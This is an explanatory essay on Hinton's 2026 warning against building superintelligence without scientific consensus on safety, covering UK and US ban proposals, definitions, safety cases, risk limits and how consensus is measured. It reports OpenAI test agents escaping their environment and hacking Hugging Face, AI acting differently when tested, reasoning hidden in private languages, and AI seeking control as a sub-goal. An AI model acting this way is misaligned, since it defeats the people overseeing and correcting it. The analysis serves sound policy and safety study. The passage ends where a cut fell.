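# Hinton's argument that building superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety is foolish

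## What Hinton said and why he said it then

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. In September 2026 he told The Times of London that humanity would be "very foolish" to develop superintelligence now, while there is no scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. He added that losing control of an AI more intelligent than people could be catastrophic and even lead to human extinction.

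Hinton issued the statement in support of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a proposed British law against developing superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, had drafted the Bill. The press reported his statement on 7 September, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Bill to the House of Commons the next day.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Companies today offer frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and Hinton worries about what their successors may become. Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. If they fail with a sufficiently capable system, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or shut it down. Hinton's requirement, the consensus condition,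 is that scientists should agree, before anyone develops superintelligence, that it can be developed safely and controllably.

### The two sentences

Apart from the phrase "very foolish", the wording of the statement is taken from two Russian reports that quoted it on the evening of 7 September, not from The Times itself. Вести.Ru's *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*, from a Russian state news site, credits The Times. ИноСМИ's *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026), from a site that translates the foreign press, is a Russian version of a Daily Mail article and quotes both sentences in full. One report translates "very foolish" as something like "extremely unwise" and the other as something like "extremely reckless", so it is risky to rely on any single adjective.

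The two reports also differ on what scientists have yet to agree about. Вести.Ru paraphrases it as the safe and controlled *use* of AI. ИноСМИ quotes Hinton directly as saying there is no consensus on whether people can keep superintelligence under control and develop it safely. The quotation is the better guide. On that reading, the danger starts while superintelligence is being built, before anybody has decided what to use it for.

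Hinton does not call for a law in either sentence. According to the headline of the translated Daily Mail article, he urged the government to ban superintelligent systems. It is reasonable to conclude that he favours a ban, since he issued the statement to support a bill that contains one, but that conclusion rests on why he issued the statement rather than on its wording. A reader could agree with everything he told The Times and still think the Bill is a bad way to act on it.

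Hinton also did not give a probability for the catastrophe. Within days, though, he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### From "you just aren't going to stop it" to backing a ban

A neural network consists of simulated neurons joined by connections, and it learns through training that adjusts the strength of those connections. Hinton did fundamental research on backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each connection contributed to an error so that the next adjustment reduces it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this line of work, according to MIT Sloan. He built his reputation at the University of Toronto and joined Google in 2013, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey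 Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). One of his students, Ilya Sutskever, became a leading scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2023) gave the best-known explanation, that he resigned so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He later told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway, but timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. At 77, he described his mission as warning people about the risks of AI and thought himself too old for further research.

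Hinton was alarmed by a comparison between brains and digital networks, which he explained to Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker in late 2023, in a conversation broadcast as WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. Rothman recalled that Hinton had once thought machines of the current standard were perhaps a hundred years away. Hinton then came to believe that they might already be as good as people, because of how they share what they learn. Ten thousand copies of one network can each study different data, and each copy can share what it learns by sending the others the changes to make to their connection strengths. People have to share knowledge by talking and writing, because their brains are wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless to another.

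In the same interview Hinton explained how he thinks people could lose control of an AI system even without a malicious programmer. To be effective, an AI system must be able to set sub-goals, just as a traveller who wants to fly home must first get to an airport. Gaining more control is a sub-goal that helps with almost any task, so Hinton argued that a system with an ordinary goal would come to treat human interference as an obstacle. Cutting the system off from physical levers and buttons would not help, since a much more intelligent system could talk people into operating them. He described the alignment problem as whether people can give such systems goals that make them useful but never make them want to take over. "Nobody knows how to do that," he said.

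Three years later he was making much the same case. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported him as warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even with no bad actor involved. This was in the same month as the Times statement and his address to a briefing for US senators at the Capitol. Reasoning alone cannot establish one step in his argument, from "more control would help" to "the system will try to get it", so that step also needs evidence of how real systems behave.

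His view of what to do about it changed much more. In the 2023 WNYC broadcast, he said of AI in general, "You just aren't going to stop it." He argued that nations compete and no one nation could stop it alone. He also thought AI would do too much good in medicine, and give too much military advantage, for people to turn it down. He said a United Nations that really worked might be able to stop it, but then doubted even that. WNYC titled the broadcast "It's Far Too Late" to stop artificial intelligence, but in the transcript those words directly follow a remark about American autonomous weapons, so it is not clear that Hinton meant them to cover AI as a whole.

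The title leaves out the other half of his answer. Rothman had asked why an ordinary person should not just want AI unplugged. Hinton replied that it was "not unreasonable" to think humanity would be better off without AI, as it might have been better off without fossil fuels, but he objected that this would not happen. When asked what people should do instead, he had no advice, and said that with climate change one at least knows what a solution looks like.

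In 2023, Hinton thought stopping AI development was defensible but hopeless. In 2026, he thinks building superintelligence is very foolish. These views are compatible, since something can be both foolish and hard to prevent. Between those dates, he began to put his name to attempts at prevention, and the target narrowed from AI in general to superintelligence. The old objection about competing nations remains a difficulty for a national ban, and neither of his September sentences answers it.

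His remarks in between were mostly about how people might live alongside smarter machines. In August 2025 he proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", meaning they would engineer models to care for and protect humans, as Fortune (2026) noted in a survey of his changing themes. In March 2026 he complained to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, that the industry was focused on short-term profits. At a 2026 conference in Geneva, covered by Black Belt News Network, he called for strict regulation and warned that it was still unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI. If he thought coexistence was impossible, he would have no reason to make scientific consensus on safety a condition, since it could never be met. He seems to regard the question as open and to want it settled before anyone builds superintelligence.

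### The Statement on Superintelligence

The condition had appeared before the Times statement, in an open letter called the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the letter on 22 October 2025, with Hinton among the signatories. Silicon Valley had ignored an earlier letter from the institute, circulated in March 2023, that asked for a six-month halt in AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

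The new text was a single sentence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, now dated March 2026, prints it in full. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Superintelligence here means AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to a short preamble, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, leading companies aim to build systems of roughly this kind within the coming decade.

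The signatories were unusually mixed. Hinton signed alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter sent out soon afterwards, put the total at almost 65,000, including eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The total shows concern among people willing to sign, but it doesn't measure scientific opinion, because the signatories were self-selected and most were not scientists in the relevant field. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that people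 can control it. The poll is relevant to the part of the demand that concerns the public, though the institute was campaigning for the position the poll supported.

Russell denied that the letter asked for a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The letter does use the word "prohibition", but his point is partly fair because the prohibition would end when stated conditions are met.

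The sentence Hinton gave The Times eleven months later sets a weaker condition than the letter. It omits the word "broad", which leaves open how much agreement would be enough. It also omits public buy-in, so under the September wording, a public that wanted no superintelligence, however safe, would have no say. And it replaces "will be done" with "can be developed".

The last change, from "can" to "will", is the one that matters. Suppose researchers agreed on a method for building a controllable superintelligence, but it added two years to the work and every company in the race was inclined to skip it. Scientists could then agree that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, but could hardly agree that it *will* be. Read strictly, the September wording requires agreement only that a safe method exists, while the letter's wording also requires agreement that developers will use it.

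Hinton's sentence looks like a common shorthand for the letter's demand rather than a considered retreat from it. Supporters of the letter had been loosening it in the same way for months. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, written around the time of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath summarised the letter as asking for scientific consensus that the work "can be done safely and controllably". He left out the word "broad" but kept the public buy-in. Another signatory, in a guest commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, wrote of consensus "that it can be developed safely". Even the institute's own announcement has a third version, in which the ban lasts until the technology *is* reliably safe and controllable, and doesn't mention scientists' opinion. Still, the shorthand is what Hinton said in September, and it is a more modest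 test than the letter's, so if nobody can pass it, nobody can pass the letter's either.

### Why September

Parliament's timetable explains why Hinton spoke when he did. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists a Ten Minute Rule Motion titled "Artificial superintelligence" for Tuesday 8 September, in the name of Sobel, the MP for Leeds Central and Headingley. Under this procedure, a backbench MP makes a short speech asking for permission to bring in a bill. Such bills seldom become law, and Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on the day that the government had declined to support this one. MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and an endorsement from a Nobel laureate the day before helps to attract it.

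In November 2024, ControlAI, the group behind the Bill, began briefing British lawmakers on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. It has since briefed more than 150 of them, as well as the Prime Minister's office. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the group, which wrote the Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

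Events that summer made people more receptive to the campaign. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel opened his case with OpenAI's admission that AI systems it was testing had looked for ways to cheat, escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the information they needed. Then on 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. These events help explain why newspapers were interested, but they are weaker evidence of why Hinton spoke, because his two sentences mentioned neither the hack nor Sanders.

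By mid-October, Hinton had also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026). An international body at least fits, in form, his 2023 point that no single nation could stop the technology.

### Words that belong to other people

Hinton's statement was part of a campaign, so it is easy to credit him with claims that others made. The most likely example is the line that "no company, government or individual knows" how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that Sobel said this in the Commons on 8 September. The two sentences quoted from The Times do not mention companies.

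Hinton has said similar things elsewhere. The closest statement in his own words is "Nobody knows how to do that", from 2023, which implicitly includes companies. In Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, the headline over his interview with the radio station LBC has him warning that no one knows how to make AI safe, but that phrase is the headline writer's paraphrase. His complaint about companies in March 2026 concerned their priorities rather than what they know.

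The distinction matters because Sobel's claim is stronger and so easier to refute. If one laboratory had a working method of control but had shown it to nobody, Sobel would be wrong, but Hinton would still be right because scientists cannot form a consensus about work they have not seen.

The Daily Mail article gives its own explanation of superintelligence as a system more powerful than any person, company or nation, whereas Hinton's sentence is about intelligence. The article ends with Hinton urging people to resist those in the technology industry who want no regulation at all, but he made that remark the year before. Sanders wants a permanent ban, meaning one with no stated condition for ending it. Hinton's phrase "now, while there is no consensus" does not commit him to such a ban.

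The lawmakers' support is also narrower than it can appear. Вести.Ru reports that more than 130 British parliamentarians back the Bill, but the document they had signed was ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. It warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a prohibition. In July, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters and described their aim as getting the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Some of them surely favour a ban, as Sobel does, but the signatures alone do not show how many.

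### The questions in order

Hinton makes a factual claim, that there is no scientific consensus on safety, and a practical one, that building superintelligence without that consensus would be very foolish. A reader judging the argument needs to take the questions in roughly this order, because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

1. What counts as superintelligence, and what would a developer have to show for "safely" and "controllably" to be true of it?
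2. How would anyone recognise a scientific consensus on this? Whose agreement counts, and how much of it is enough?
3. What does the behaviour of current AI systems show about people's ability to control much more capable ones?
4. Does any company now have a method, and evidence for it, that would meet the condition?
5. If none does, is it foolish to build anyway? Waiting has costs, and a developer who stops may only hand the lead to one who does not.
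6. Would the proposed bans prevent the building, and what would have to happen before they ended?

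## What "superintelligence", "safely" and "controllably" require

The people who campaign alongside Hinton disagree about what superintelligence is. Several companies may already be selling one under the loosest of their definitions, though nobody has built one under the strictest. Hinton did not define the term for The Times, so anyone who applies his test has to choose a definition.

### Three definitions

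The most demanding definition is in the preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence. The blogger thezvi quotes it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*: superintelligence "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" includes the best person at each task, so a system that writes better fiction than most novelists but worse than a great one doesn't qualify. The definition in Hardin's announcement of the letter is less demanding because it requires superiority at most cognitive tasks rather than essentially all of them.

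ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. Section 3 covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Such a system need not be better than people at law or physics. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal with Sobel to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, uses a different definition. It covers systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, and apparently a system must be able to do all three.

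*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a proposal by US Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, counts an AI system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

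### The strongest public models of late 2026

By the Statement's definition, the models that companies offer to the public in late 2026 are not superintelligent. In a podcast interview on 6 October, Hinton described giving one of them, GPT, an idea for an algorithm that he had thought of thirty years earlier. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account on a Chinese technology site, the model designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results in minutes, work that would once have taken about a week. Choosing the problem and interpreting the results still depended on his decades of research. Two weeks later he called it plausible that AI could exceed human performance at almost all intellectual tasks within the next decade, which suggests that he doesn't think it has happened yet.

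The same models probably qualify under the American definition. Sanders and Casar ask only that a system match "human" performance over a broad range of tasks, without saying which human. These models write software, draft contracts, translate and prove theorems, and an average adult is not hard to match at any of these. The two lawmakers almost certainly don't intend this result. Their summary also proposes a pause on advanced AI until a new regulator has set up a process for reviewing models, and if every strong model already counted as superintelligence, the regulator would have very little left to review. Someone would still have to narrow the wording before anyone could enforce it.

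The British definition is the hardest to apply. ControlAI's draft lists warning signs, which it calls precursor skills: attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each with little or no human direction. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the first of these skills. But they were systems under test rather than public models, and they broke into a company, not a police force or an army. Section 3 requires the ability to circumvent the state and seriously damage national security by doing so, and nobody has shown that a public model can do that. A prosecutor would have some room to argue otherwise, since any program that hides a crime from the police could be said to "circumvent" them.

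A system can also meet the British draft's definition but not the Statement's. The British draft covers a specialised hacking system that could black out the country's military communications but could not summarise a novel, and perhaps the American wording about disempowerment does too. Under the Statement's definition, that system is a very dangerous narrow tool rather than a superintelligence.

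Hinton's sentence is about an AI more intelligent than people, so the Statement's definition fits his argument best. But if superintelligence by that definition does not exist yet, all the evidence about its safety has to come from weaker systems, and scientists have to judge how far that evidence applies to superintelligence.

### "Can" and "will"

Hinton's September wording requires agreement that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, and the Statement's wording requires agreement that it *will* be. A laboratory might have a method that every competent critic accepts. It trains its system in ten stages, and after each stage outside testers spend three months with the system on computers that have no internet connection before training resumes. At the seventh stage, a rival announces a better model. The laboratory cuts the testing to two weeks and connects the test machines to the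 internet so the testers can work faster. The method is still sound, and superintelligence can still be developed safely, but this laboratory is no longer doing so.

Something similar happened in 1984 at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the toxic chemical it stored cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it off. On the night of the leak, which killed thousands of people, the refrigeration was off, the scrubber was on standby and the flare tower was out of service for repairs. Engineers still argue about whether the equipment could have handled a leak of that size even if it had all been running.

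A little arithmetic shows how much of the risk can lie in this gap. Suppose that a developer who follows the method has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, that a developer who skips it has a one in ten chance, and that there is a 5% chance of skipping. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. Almost none of it comes from flaws in the method, so making the method a thousand times better would barely change the total. To get the overall risk down to two in a million, the chance of skipping would have to fall to one in 100,000. That is a claim about managers, investors and inspectors, and an expert on neural networks has no special authority to make it.

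Hinton seems to care about the gap, whichever verb he used in September. In the October podcast he favoured a rule like the one for new medicines, requiring developers to prove to independent assessors that a model is safe before releasing it. According to Ma, Hinton had already told The Atlantic that the leading laboratories' support for slowing down was better than nothing but not good enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators. ControlAI trusts promises even less, and its draft would bar companies from citing voluntary safety codes as a defence.

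The comparison with medicines has a weakness. A new drug does nothing until somebody takes it, so a regulator can safely wait until the company wants to sell it. An AI agent can act while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's did. Approval before release therefore comes too late for a system that escapes during development, the stage Hinton's statement to The Times was about. Enforcing that statement would require a regulator's approval before the training run began.

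### A system can be safe without being controllable

"Safely" and "controllably" are different requirements. A system that nobody can control might, in principle, do no harm, and a perfectly controllable system is dangerous if the wrong person controls it. Hinton worries, for example, about what goals Vladimir Putin might give such a system.

Hinton gave The Atlantic an example that shows the difference between safety and control. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one works out that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in, and looks for another way. The smarter agent is safer because it understands what people meant and is willing to act on it, but they have no more control over it than over the other one.

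Control also requires people to know when to shut a system down, and Hinton expects that to get harder. *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reported his prediction that humans will one day fail to understand some of the things AI tells them, just as rats do not understand prime numbers. He has also said he would not be surprised if AI systems developed their own language for thinking, according to eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*. Supervisors could then no longer check a system by reading its reasoning. They might keep the legal right and the physical means to shut it down but have no good way to decide whether they should.

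### Maternal care

Hinton does not think people will stay in charge of systems much smarter than they are. He told the political scientist Ian Bremmer in a GZERO Media (2025) interview that smarter things generally end up in charge of less smart things, and suggested that people stop trying to dominate AI and build it to care about them instead. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, had reported this suggestion from a conference that August.

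The proposal builds on Hinton's argument about sub-goals. If any advanced AI will come to pursue survival and control, and people cannot remove those goals, they need to add a stronger one. Hinton looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. *Cambiarán todas las familias*, in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, quotes him as saying that the only model is a mother. A baby can control its mother because she cares what happens to it.

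Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same August conference, thought the proposal framed the matter the wrong way. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, whereas Hinton's proposal likens people to babies, who have little of either. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more receptive but changed the proposal. He wanted developers to build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans. That version keeps people in command, which Hinton thinks is unrealistic.

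Hinton compares the concern a superintelligence should have for people to a mother's care for her child, but he has not offered a design for it. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, through hormones and brain circuits that scientists only partly understand, and it still fails in some mothers. A developer who wanted to follow Hinton's advice would need to know what to train for and how to tell real concern for people from a good imitation of it.

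Hinton himself questioned, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last if the system could modify its own code. EFE reported his remarks, which EconoTimes relayed in *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. A human mother cannot edit her attachment to her child, but a system that rewrites its own code or trains its own successor could lose its attachment to people, on purpose or by accident.

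The first of these worries has a decent answer. A system that cares about people has a reason to preserve that care, because it can foresee that a version of itself without it would treat them worse. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that AI systems would try to preserve their goals. But this doesn't prevent accidental changes. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving the care intact, the chance that it survives a thousand rewrites is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A system that checked its work would do better, but it would have to be very careful, and earlier rewrites would already have altered the mind doing the checking.

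### Would a benevolent system pass Hinton's own test?

Suppose, generously, that the system's care for people lasts and does protect them, but nobody can switch it off. The system would then pass the test for safety but fail the one for control.

Hinton doubts that a caring system would let people stay in control, even though most people want to. He told The Atlantic that a "very benevolent, superintelligent AI" would push people aside only when that was essential to its task, but that if it were much smarter than them, it would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

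In the fuller Russian version of Hinton's statement, scientists have not agreed on, among other things, whether people can keep superintelligence under control. This suggests that "controllably" describes the finished system. Grammatically, the word could instead describe the process of development, and developers would then meet the requirement if they stayed in control until they switched the system on.

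So a benevolent but uncontrollable superintelligence fails the test. This is a problem for Hinton because he expects any system much smarter than humans to be uncontrollable. If he is right, no research could meet the "controllably" requirement, and a ban that lasted until scientists agreed would be permanent in practice, though he never asked for a permanent one.

His views probably fit together best as advice for two situations. Building superintelligence now is foolish, but if people build it anyway, they had better make it care about them. He gave the second piece of advice in One Decision's podcast *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, where he saw no chance of stopping AI development and called a benevolent superintelligence "the only hope". He was blunter by October 2026, when he told The Telegraph that developers should make AI systems really care about people and that "if we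 don't do that, we're toast", as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*. An emergency plan like this does not have to pass the test for deciding to build superintelligence.

He could also drop "controllably" and ask only for safety. Some people would accept that trade if the machine were kind enough. They would be giving up control based on a forecast of its motives, and they could not take it back if the forecast were wrong. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told the Guardian in the interview that Constantin covered.

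### Bengio's alternative

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, wants safety that does not depend on a machine's kindness. When he signed the Statement, he said that scientists must find a way to build AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", either because its own aims are wrong or because somebody misuses it. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue a design he calls Scientist AI.

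A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain observed data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Hinton's argument about sub-goals would not apply to such a system, because a system that is not trying to achieve anything has no reason to seek control. Bengio also proposes using a Scientist AI as a guard for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if the estimate was above a set limit.

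If the design works, it would be both safe and controllable, as Hinton's test requires. But a system that answers any question well is easy to turn into an agent, using a short program that repeatedly queries it for the next step and carries out the answer. A truthful answer about how to make a pathogen can also lead to deaths without the system ever acting, so "incapable of harming" has to include reliably refusing such requests. And because companies earn money from agents, everyone might build those instead, even if Bengio shows that a safe kind of superintelligence is possible.

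If his Scientist AI outperformed every human at nearly every cognitive task, it would be a superintelligence under the Statement and the American proposal. But section 3 of ControlAI's draft covers only systems able to do serious damage, so it would not apply to a Scientist AI that could not harm anyone.

### What a safety case would contain

Engineers in other dangerous industries typically argue that something is safe enough for a stated use by writing a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. British law has required one for every offshore oil and gas platform since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

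A safety case for a superintelligence would start with a falsifiable claim that a system with specified training, hardware and access to the outside world has less than a stated chance per year of causing a stated harm. The developer would then list the ways this claim could be false, including theft of the model, misuse by its owners and deception of its testers. For each one, the developer would give an argument, the evidence for it, and the observation that would show it was mistaken. Because the danger begins during development, the developer would need to write a version of the case before training started and a new one before each large increase in capability.

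In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the available arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers say it is safe.

For early language models, developers could mostly argue that the models were unable to do serious harm. They could not argue this for a superintelligence unless Bengio's approach succeeds. Outside controls become weaker as the system becomes smarter than the people who designed those controls. Relying on AI advisers would still require a safety case for the advisers. The remaining argument is that the system is trustworthy, which is also what Hinton's idea of maternal care depends on.

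Hinton has pointed to one reason trustworthiness is hard to demonstrate. He told The Telegraph that a recent paper showed AI changing its behaviour when it thinks people are testing it. If a system does this, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Hinton was arguing that AI is conscious, a much more contentious claim that a safety assessor can ignore.

The proposed laws contain only parts of this. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament what threats the government's rules on precursor skills address, how each precaution reduces them, and why the precautions together give "a reasonable degree of assurance". That is a kind of safety case, but the government writes it rather than the developer, and it does not cover superintelligence itself, for which the draft has no approval process. Sanders and Casar's proposed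 agency would write rules for the safe development of other advanced AI. Neither document sets a numerical limit on risk.

### How small a risk?

"Safely" must mean with an acceptably low risk, because a standard of zero risk would rule out every reactor and airliner. Regulators in those industries set numerical limits on risk, and Stuart Russell has proposed one for AI. In December 2025 he said he was looking for proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million.

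| Event | Limit or estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million per reactor per year | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | US and European aviation regulators |
| Loss of control of AI | 1 in 100 million per year | Russell's proposal |
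| AI wipes out humanity | 10% to 20% in the coming decades | Hinton's estimate |

Russell described his figure as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. It is much stricter than the American goals in the table, and it should be, because a reactor accident would not kill everyone. British safety regulators treat an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its probability is higher than one in 5,000 per year. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be rarer than about one in 800 billion per year. Nobody could show that anything meets that limit, so it is no use as a rule, but it suggests that Russell's figure is not unreasonable.

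Hinton's estimate covers several decades, while Russell's limit is for one year. If "the coming decades" means thirty years and the risk is spread evenly over them, a 10% chance of extinction is about one in 285 per year, or roughly 350,000 times Russell's limit. Hinton has also given a lower estimate. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview in El País, quotes him in its headline as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us", only days after Constantin reported the 10% to 20%. Spread over thirty years, 1% is about one in 3,000 per year, which is still more than 30,000 times Russell's limit.

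Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has dismissed the 10% to 20% figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that no calculation lies behind the estimate, whereas the aviation limit was calculated. When regulators set that limit, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents, and engineers assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically. Dividing one in a million by ten and then by a hundred gives one in a billion. Superintelligence has no comparable accident record. But that is just as much a problem for anyone who says the risk is small, and under a safety case the developer has to supply the number.

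Testing alone could not supply it. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in N trials takes about 3N trials without a failure. For Russell's limit, that means 300 million years of failure-free operation, or 300 million independent copies running for a year without a failure, in conditions like those of real use. Aviation regulators faced the same difficulty with flight software, and they check how programmers specified, wrote and reviewed the code instead of requiring a measured failure rate. A frontier model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line, so an inspector using the same approach would have far less to check.

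## How to tell whether a scientific consensus exists

Hinton is right that, by any reasonable way of counting, there is no scientific consensus today that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. The method of counting still matters because, under the Statement on Superintelligence, a prohibition would last at least until such a consensus appeared, and companies with a great deal of money at stake would want to argue that it had. Neither Hinton nor the Statement specifies which scientists count, how many must agree or who would announce the result. Climate scientists and molecular biologists have faced the same choices.

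### How climate scientists and biologists did it

Climate researchers have measured agreement by reading papers. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues collected 11,944 abstracts on global warming or global climate change and rated whether each endorsed the view that people are causing the warming. About 33% endorsed it, 1% rejected it or were uncertain, and 66% took no position. The famous 97% figure is the share of abstracts taking a position that endorsed the view.

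Leaving out the two-thirds of papers that took no position was reasonable, since a paper on sea ice doesn't need to restate the cause of global warming, just as a paper on cholera doesn't need to defend the germ theory of disease. The same count would be much less useful for AI. Most papers on language models don't mention superintelligence because they study something else, and that can't be taken as agreement that superintelligence is safe.

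The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks a group of scientists to assess the research. Governments and scientific organisations nominate the authors, who revise their drafts in response to outside reviewers. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and addressed over 78,000 review comments. Delegates from the member governments then approved the summary line by line. The authors rate the evidence for a finding separately from the level of agreement about it. They also define terms such as "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%.

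The IPCC took three decades to conclude, in 2021, that human influence on the climate was unequivocal. In 1990 it thought scientists would probably need ten years or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. In 2001 it judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It judged it very likely in 2007 that people had caused most of it, and extremely likely in 2013.

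Molecular biologists moved much faster. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Researchers seem to have complied. The following February about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and sorted the possible experiments by estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, and many would also require bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments would stay off limits. On the last morning nearly everyone voted for this scheme. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on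 it in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared hazards failed to appear.

The scientists at Asilomar agreed on which recombinant DNA experiments could go ahead and under what precautions, without ever agreeing that the technology was safe. AI researchers could aim for the same kind of agreement, which is more practical than a consensus on safety. It would be harder for them, though, because an AI company that paused might lose its business, while the biologists gave up some months of publications.

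### Which experts

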